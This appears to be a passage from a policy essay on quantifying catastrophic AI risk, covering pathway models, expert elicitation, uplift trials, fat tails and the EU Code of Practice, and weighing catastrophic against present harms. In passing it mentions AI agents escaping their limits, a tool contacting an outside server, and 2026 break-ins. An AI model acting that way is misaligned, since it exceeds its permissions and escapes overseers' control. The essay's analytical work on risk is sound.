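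*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network in the same way. An AI system can also develop ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

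Their version therefore uses broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten or more, instead of exact probabilities. The assessor considers a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and connections it has, and the parts of society it could affect. She takes each aspect in turn and works out what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. For the benefits tool, she might keep the model as it is and suppose that it could reach every network in the department. She also records her assumptions, so that a reviewer can see which ones the result depends on. Murray and colleagues summarise the formula for likelihood as follows, where the vertical line means "given that":

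P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues sacrifice precision for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That suits an organisation worried about missing a danger, but Murray and colleagues warn that the method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

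The nonprofit SaferAI, where Murray and several colleagues work, goes into more detail on fewer scenarios. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely they are to succeed at each stage, and how much damage a successful attack does. They start with attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how each number would change if the attackers had a model with particular test results. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to estimate how likely different amounts of damage are.

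Murray and colleagues have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as the gradual catastrophes Kasirzadeh describes. One risk model can also take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills, which a developer might be able to manage but a benefits office could not.

### A four-step chain

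The invented example below estimates the chance that an AI-aided attack on a power grid causes many deaths in a given year. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and each could plausibly be three times higher or lower than the best guess.

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts an attack | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |
| It enters the operator's network | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |
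| It reaches the control systems | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |
| The blackout lasts long enough to kill many people | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |
| **All four steps** | **1 in 10,000** | **About 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 120** |

The top of each step's range is 9 times the bottom. Over four steps the factor is 9^4, or 6,561, in the worst case, where every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. If we also treat the ranges as 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale, the final range would run from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100, a factor of 81. Independence is doubtful when the same experts estimate all four steps, because someone who overestimates hackers at one step will probably overestimate them at the next.

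Small effects also multiply. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the last three steps by 40%, the overall chance would rise by a factor of 1.4^3, or about 2.7, even though no single test had shown a large effect.

Ignoring the words "given that" in the formula can make the estimate far too low. Suppose one group in ten is skilled and succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time, while the others always fail. The average success rate at each step, counting all groups, is 9%. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.07%, but the true chance that a randomly chosen group completes all three steps is 7.3%, a hundred times higher. Only skilled groups reach the second step, so the analyst should use their 90% success rate for the second and third steps instead of the 9% average.

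Even a wide range can be more useful than a single guess if it shows where the uncertainty comes from. In this example, engineers could narrow the estimate for the last step considerably by studying how long the grid would take to restart. They could narrow the estimate for the first step much less, because it depends on what strangers decide to do.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI tried to estimate one step of a similar chain, in which a criminal group attacks a large American company with deceptive emails. At this step, the group writes and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at it without AI. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench,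 a set of hacking exercises. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest one its AI model could solve.

The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and models that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The models of the time included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, so the lower range is now mostly of historical interest. The upper range is wide because the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. One group thought a model that could solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought real attacks were too messy for isolated exercises to reveal much.

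Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them because of misunderstandings. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each harder task. The percentages therefore deserve little weight. The disagreement is still informative, because more exercises of the same kind would not settle it. Settling it would require measuring how much a model helps people with something closer to a real attack.

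The experts could at least draw on decades of cyberattack records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity has no comparable database of attacks, so experts have to rely much more on reasoning about events that have not occurred. This makes experiments especially valuable in biology.

### What an experiment can supply

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of harmless biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave some people access to AI models and others only ordinary internet access. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After pooling the results for the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied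 success on a typical task by 1.4, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A pathway model could use that interval as its estimate for one step. The interval makes a tenfold effect on tasks like these very unlikely, but AI could still have more than doubled people's success or slightly reduced it. If the same interval applied to three steps, and the true value was at the same end each time, the combined effect would be 0.4 times at the low end and 18 times at the high end. The trial also did not measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain dangerous materials, or how much a model from late 2026 would help.

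AI helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The reported factor of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On a long-form virology test, however, novices with only the internet did about as well as those with models. An assessor would probably overestimate the danger by applying the computer result to the laboratory step, and might underestimate it by applying the laboratory result to the planning step.

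Small trials can also encourage false confidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 participants tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either the new Beam model or the existing Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. The developer warned that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because even if all 20 people had failed completely at a task, the rule of three would still allow a success rate of up to 15%.

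Developers need more widely agreed methods for turning such results into an estimate. The EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

A careful analysis may still reach a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should rarely accept it as it stands. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated that chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

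P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of that total comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

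A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds: a general theory that doesn't apply, a model of the particular case that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. Medical staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained errors.

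In physics, the stated probability of a disaster can differ enormously from the actual probability. Before the Large Hadron Collider began running, some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure expresses the strength of the physicist's conclusion, not the probability of disaster.

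AI safety arguments are much less secure than physics. Suppose a developer concludes that its model has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 20,000. Improving the original estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change that total. Adding a second argument with the same 5% chance of a flaw would reduce the chance that both are flawed to 0.25%, and the total risk to about 1 in 400,000, but only if the two arguments are independent. If both assume that the test environment has no route to the internet, a mistake about that could undermine both. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in July 2026.

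Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty could just as well make the true risk lower, but when the reported probability is close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. The correction matters much less when the starting estimate is large. A panel that puts a risk at 10% gains little from this formula, and correcting a flaw in its reasoning might well lower the figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical, arguing that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who estimates that chance is guessing. They are right, but a rough guess is enough to show that a claimed one-in-a-billion risk can't be taken literally.

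### Fat tails

A probability for "a catastrophe" also doesn't show how bad the catastrophe might be. Climate economists have debated this problem in detail. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) deals with fat tails, where the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. In an invented example, the chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people in a year is 1 in 1,000. A disaster ten times larger is 100 times less likely if the tail is thin, but only five times less likely if it is fat.

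| Deaths | Expected deaths a year, thin tail | Expected deaths a year, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 8 |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 16 |
| 100 million | 0.00001 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 64 |
| **Total** | **About 1.1** | **127** |

An assessor could leave out everything above 10,000 deaths with almost no effect on the expected harm if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, half of the expected harm is in the last row, which she knows least about.

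Weitzman argued that a lack of data can create a fat tail. When scientists have few observations, they are unsure how widely outcomes vary as well as what the average is, so they have to assign more probability to extreme outcomes. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that people value each remaining dollar more and more as they approach having nothing. The expected loss can then be infinite, and a cost-benefit analysis can't set a sensible limit on how much to spend. He called this the dismal theorem. An analyst can avoid infinity by capping the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

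Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and society places an unlimited value on avoiding total ruin. Under the second condition, taken literally, people would give up almost everything to remove a minute chance of any catastrophe, including an asteroid impact, and nobody behaves this way. He also stressed that societies can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

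Nordhaus's point about learning applies better to some AI risks than to others. If benefits offices gradually become dependent on one model, governments have years to notice and respond. They may have no such chance with a biological attack or after a developer has published a dangerous model's weights. There is not enough evidence to say how fat the tail of AI risk is, so an assessor can't assume that Weitzman's conditions hold. But a developer that reports only the most likely size of a disaster may leave out most of the expected harm.

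### Forecasting capabilities

Some of these problems are less severe if developers forecast what their models will be able to do instead of how often a catastrophe will follow. The EU's Code of Practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires signatories to estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions.

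This is close to the milestone forecasting that Narayanan and Kapoor support, because a developer can find out within a few years whether its forecast was right. If 15 developers each made one forecast for each of the Code's four specified risks, the AI Office would have 60 forecasts to check. It could then notice if developers consistently expected dangerous capabilities too late, but it couldn't learn from the forecasts how often anyone used those capabilities to cause harm.

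The Code also lets developers take account of forecasts they produce together, and in 2026 the taskforce in which signatories meet the AI Office discussed pooling them. A shared forecast would draw on knowledge that no single company has, but it could also make companies' mistakes more alike, since those that see a published average may adjust their own forecasts towards it. At its meeting on 17 July, the taskforce discussed how information about models' real-world use could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information might eventually provide base rates for some early steps, such as how often users try to get past a safeguard.

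Developers can also base their decisions on capability thresholds, such as the tiers that the Code requires. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) contrasts these with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and size of the harm itself. In aviation, for example, American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours (Murray et al.). A comparable rule for AI might set a maximum chance of 1,000 deaths a year, but a developer couldn't reliably show that it had met the limit. It can test a model's capabilities much more easily.

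A capability threshold also lets people act together without agreeing on a probability. One adviser may put the yearly chance of an AI-aided biological attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, yet both may support stronger safeguards once a model helps 40% of novices finish a difficult laboratory task.

Someone still had to choose the 40% threshold, and it could be cautious or reckless depending on how many people would attempt an attack, which no test of the model can measure. Suppose ten people a year would try with the model's help, and one in 1,000 of those who mastered the laboratory task would go on to cause mass deaths. At a 40% success rate, the expected number of such attacks is 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years. If 100 people a year would try, it is one every 25 years. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds can help companies set their capability thresholds.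 Using them this way would at least make companies write down how many attempts they expect, and a regulator could then dispute the estimate.

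## Whether catastrophic-risk questions draw attention away from present harms

Some critics fear that institutions will focus on catastrophic risks and neglect present harms. Both kinds of work need skilled staff, whether to estimate how many people might attempt an attack or to find out why a benefits tool refuses some claimants more often than others.

### The critics' case

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models, whose listed authors objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't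 have." DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations deploying automated systems. It calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Meredith Whittaker, quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, argues that AI systems already put low-wage workers, disabled people and others at risk. If governments wait for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", she says, they imply that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the criticism to the global South, whose "actual suffering" can be ignored while existential fears in rich countries attract investment.

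This criticism is strongest when applied to impact assessments. Affected people and their advocates fought for these forms, and immigration lawyers in Canada already use them. An official has limited time to complete one. If nobody in her office can answer a question, she will probably copy a paragraph from someone else's form, and she may start doing the same for questions she could have answered. American agencies made a similar complaint about worst-case analysis. Developers may also benefit when attention shifts to catastrophic risks. A company accused of discrimination can be asked for its refusal rates, but one that warns about a distant superintelligence has no comparable data to disclose, and the warning makes the company seem responsible and its product sound powerful.

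The critics have not changed their minds as models have improved. Emily Bender, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025 and argued on KQED that AI's boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin. In May 2026, their *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat.

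*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and finds several of them weak. For example, a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of extinction is that ChatGPT attracted the money and worries about extinction followed. Companies' recent communications also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which is odd if they hope to hide those harms. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

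"Distraction" can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that lawmakers leave those harms out of the rules, or that officials spend less time on them. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a survey of the public can't show how officials spend their time.

### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups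 would read about different topics in the same tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. "Not significant" means the change was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

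| Rating | Earlier study (3,000 people) | Third study (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

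The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. The critics' prediction held only in the bottom row, where the second study found a fall of 0.42 points. The larger third study did not replicate this result. Its reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall that large is unlikely, though a very small one is possible. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

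In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which ones move people to act. They concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as job losses and damage to mental health. Campaigns about extinction, they write, have not produced sustained public action. This suggests that warning about extinction is a weak way to mobilize people, but it doesn't settle whether worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms.

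Some readers overstate the results of the survey experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The participants read only a few headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of alarming coverage might do. They also rated each kind of harm separately and could give every one the top rating, whereas an office with 20 days for an assessment has to divide that time among the harms it examines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reads the study as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

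### Political space and the EU Code's third draft

The clearest case of a rule downgrading present harms is the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the second draft, published in December 2024, required developers to assess large-scale illegal discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human oversight. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", which also included risks to privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. Developers had to assess a risk on this list only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to "high-impact capabilities", which a model has if it is at least as capable as the leading models of its day.

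The drafters called many of the demoted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, including other parts of the AI Act, data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms.

In an angry *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the Act, told the responsible Commission vice-president that making assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention". The eight signatories came from several political groups. They argued that the drafters had confused which developers have extra duties with which risks those developers must assess. A model's capabilities help decide whether its developer has extra duties, but a developer that has them must assess all the model's systemic risks, including those that come from its enormous number of users.

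The Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, examined the claim that other laws would fill the gap. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that most organisations don't have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment, and that Article 9 may not cover bias in a model someone else built. The platform rules on risk assessment apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The benefits office would therefore have much the same trouble with bias in the model as with weapons, since it can measure refusals but can't retrain the model.

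CDT also argued that discrimination qualifies even under the drafters' narrow test. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If discrimination can get worse as models advance, it is at least partly a risk of advanced capabilities.

*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) argued that, because of the change, developers would choose which risks to assess instead of investigating what their models did, and outside assessors would then examine only those risks. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gave the example of DeepSeek's R1 model. Even if the Commission designated R1 as posing systemic risk, its developer could sign the Code and never address the harmful bias that testers had found. Reporters Without Borders left the talks on 2 April, complaining of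 the technology industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*.

The final Code, published in July 2025, restored some of what the third draft had removed.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control or oversight | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
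| Discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | For "potential consideration" | The developer must consider it when listing possible systemic risks |
| When a developer must fully assess discrimination | Always | If foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | If the developer identifies it as a systemic risk of the model |

Under the final *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can no longer ignore discrimination, but it can stop assessing the risk once it decides that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The experts who led the drafting also urged the Commission to state that it would enforce these duties only for risks specific to frontier AI. If the Commission agreed, discrimination could again receive less attention, even if the Code's text stayed the same.

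Reactions to the Code were mixed. WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed the wider definition of systemic risk. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, who had signed the negotiators' letter, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But he also joined other members of the European Parliament in objecting to late changes that weakened risk assessment. An industry association still found the Code too prescriptive.

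It is harder to say whether a focus on catastrophic risks caused the demotion. The third draft's optional list also included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, which could themselves be catastrophic. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. If the drafters were shortening the list to please developers, deleting loss of control might only have shortened it further. But the critics can fairly reply that the drafters kept a largely hypothetical danger and dropped a documented one.

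The two camps were not always opponents. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) recommend that the next version of the Code list discrimination explicitly. They thank experts from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, for contributing to the paper. The institute may not endorse every recommendation, but its experts' involvement suggests that people worried about extinction can help a campaign for stronger rules on discrimination.

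### Assessors' hours

There is much less evidence about the time officials spend. Canada's published forms show the points for each answer but not how long anyone spent on it, and there seems to be no study comparing the quality of longer and shorter impact assessments. People tend to give shorter and more uniform answers towards the end of a long survey. Officials may be more careful than survey respondents, because they are at work and a senior colleague has to approve what they write.

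The Code suggests that developers give an evaluation team at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods. At that minimum, one team testing the four compulsory risks one after another would need 80 business days, or 100 if discrimination were added. A large company can run the tests in parallel, but it has to find qualified people for each, so it has a reason to want a short list of risks.

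Suppose an office that deploys an AI tool spends 20 staff days assessing it, and extra questions about permissions, shutdown and the underlying model would take three days. If the office gets no more time, it has 15% less for the rest of the assessment. If it gets three more days, claimants lose nothing and taxpayers pay for the extra work. If each of the 97 institutions under Canada's directive assessed ten tools, the extra questions would take 2,910 staff days, or about a year's work for 13 people.

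A single screening question would take far less time. The form could ask whether the tool, through its own permissions or connections, could interrupt an essential service or cause many deaths, and only offices that answered "yes" would see the remaining questions on catastrophic risk. Screening the same 970 assessments at half an hour each would take 485 hours, or about 65 working days. A hurried official can answer "no" without much thought, but that would be harder if the form also required a list of the systems the tool can reach.

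The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that no provider or deployer in its sample had a structured way of assessing rights. Adding questions about catastrophic risk might therefore take little effort away from that work, since organisations are barely doing it. But it seems at least as reasonable to conclude, as critics do, that an office that can't yet assess discrimination should learn to do so before taking on a harder subject.

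### Measures that serve both aims

Present and catastrophic harms compete less for time when one piece of work covers both, as incident reporting can. As CDT notes, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so one reporting system can cover both a pattern of biased decisions and an agent that escapes its limits. A log of the benefits tool's actions would help a claimant's lawyer reconstruct a refusal and help a security team see that the tool had contacted an outside server.

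Testing for catastrophic risks and testing for present harms overlap less. Outside auditors need access to the model, secure facilities and a contract whatever they are testing, and a developer can arrange these once. But the tests themselves require different expertise, so the two teams can share very little of the work. An expert in virology, for example, can't judge whether a tool treats disability claims fairly.

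*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that the harms of existing AI systems can make existential risks worse. If so, reducing those harms would also reduce existential risk. This argument fits Kasirzadeh's account of gradual catastrophe well, but the paper proposes mechanisms without estimating the size of their effects, so an office can't use it to decide how to divide its time between present harms and catastrophic risks.

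Leaving a question out can also do harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". An office that never asks about permissions may leave its tool with the power to stop every payment. The claimants who would go without food or heating if payments stopped are the people the critics want to protect, so the two sides want much the same thing on questions about the tool's own access. They conflict mainly over questions the office cannot answer, such as whether a stranger will misuse the model.

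Some dangers once considered hypothetical have also become present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyberattacks. Asking whether an AI agent can reach other networks now addresses something that has already happened, in the break-ins of 2026.

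### An experiment on assessors

A randomised trial could settle much of the argument about hours. Researchers would write a file on an invented benefits tool and hide ten problems in it. Eight would be ordinary, such as a higher refusal rate for people with rare conditions or a letter that fails to mention the right of appeal. Two would concern severe harm, such as an unnecessary power to release payments and an open connection to the internet. Officials who do this kind of work would each assess the tool in the same limited time, using one of four forms assigned at random:

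- the standard form
- the standard form with one screening question
- the standard form with five questions about catastrophic risk
- the standard form with five more questions about ordinary harms.

Graders who didn't know which form an official had used would count the problems found. The last form separates the effect of length from that of subject. If officials found fewer ordinary problems with both longer forms, length would be the cause, and any five extra questions would do the same damage. If they found fewer only with the catastrophic questions, the critics would be right about the subject itself. The graders should also check whether officials with the catastrophic questions found more of the two severe problems, since otherwise the questions would take time and achieve nothing.

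The trial would need about 160 officials, 40 for each form, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of one problem between two forms at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that officials using the standard form find five of the eight ordinary problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Detecting a drop of half a problem would take about 640 officials, or 160 per form. Because so few AIAs have been published in Canada, the researchers would probably have to recruit data protection staff as well, and perhaps work in several countries.

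A second version of the trial should let officials ask for more time. In a real office, the extra questions may lead a manager to extend the deadline or bring in a security specialist who would not otherwise have seen the tool. A trial with a fixed time limit would miss both effects and overstate displacement.

Canada could also cheaply test how catastrophic-risk questions affect real assessments, because departments fill in the questionnaire online. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could add the questions for half of new projects over two years, then compare projects with and without them on how much text offices copied from earlier forms and how many safeguards they added for claimants. Because so few assessments are published each year, the test could detect only a large effect.
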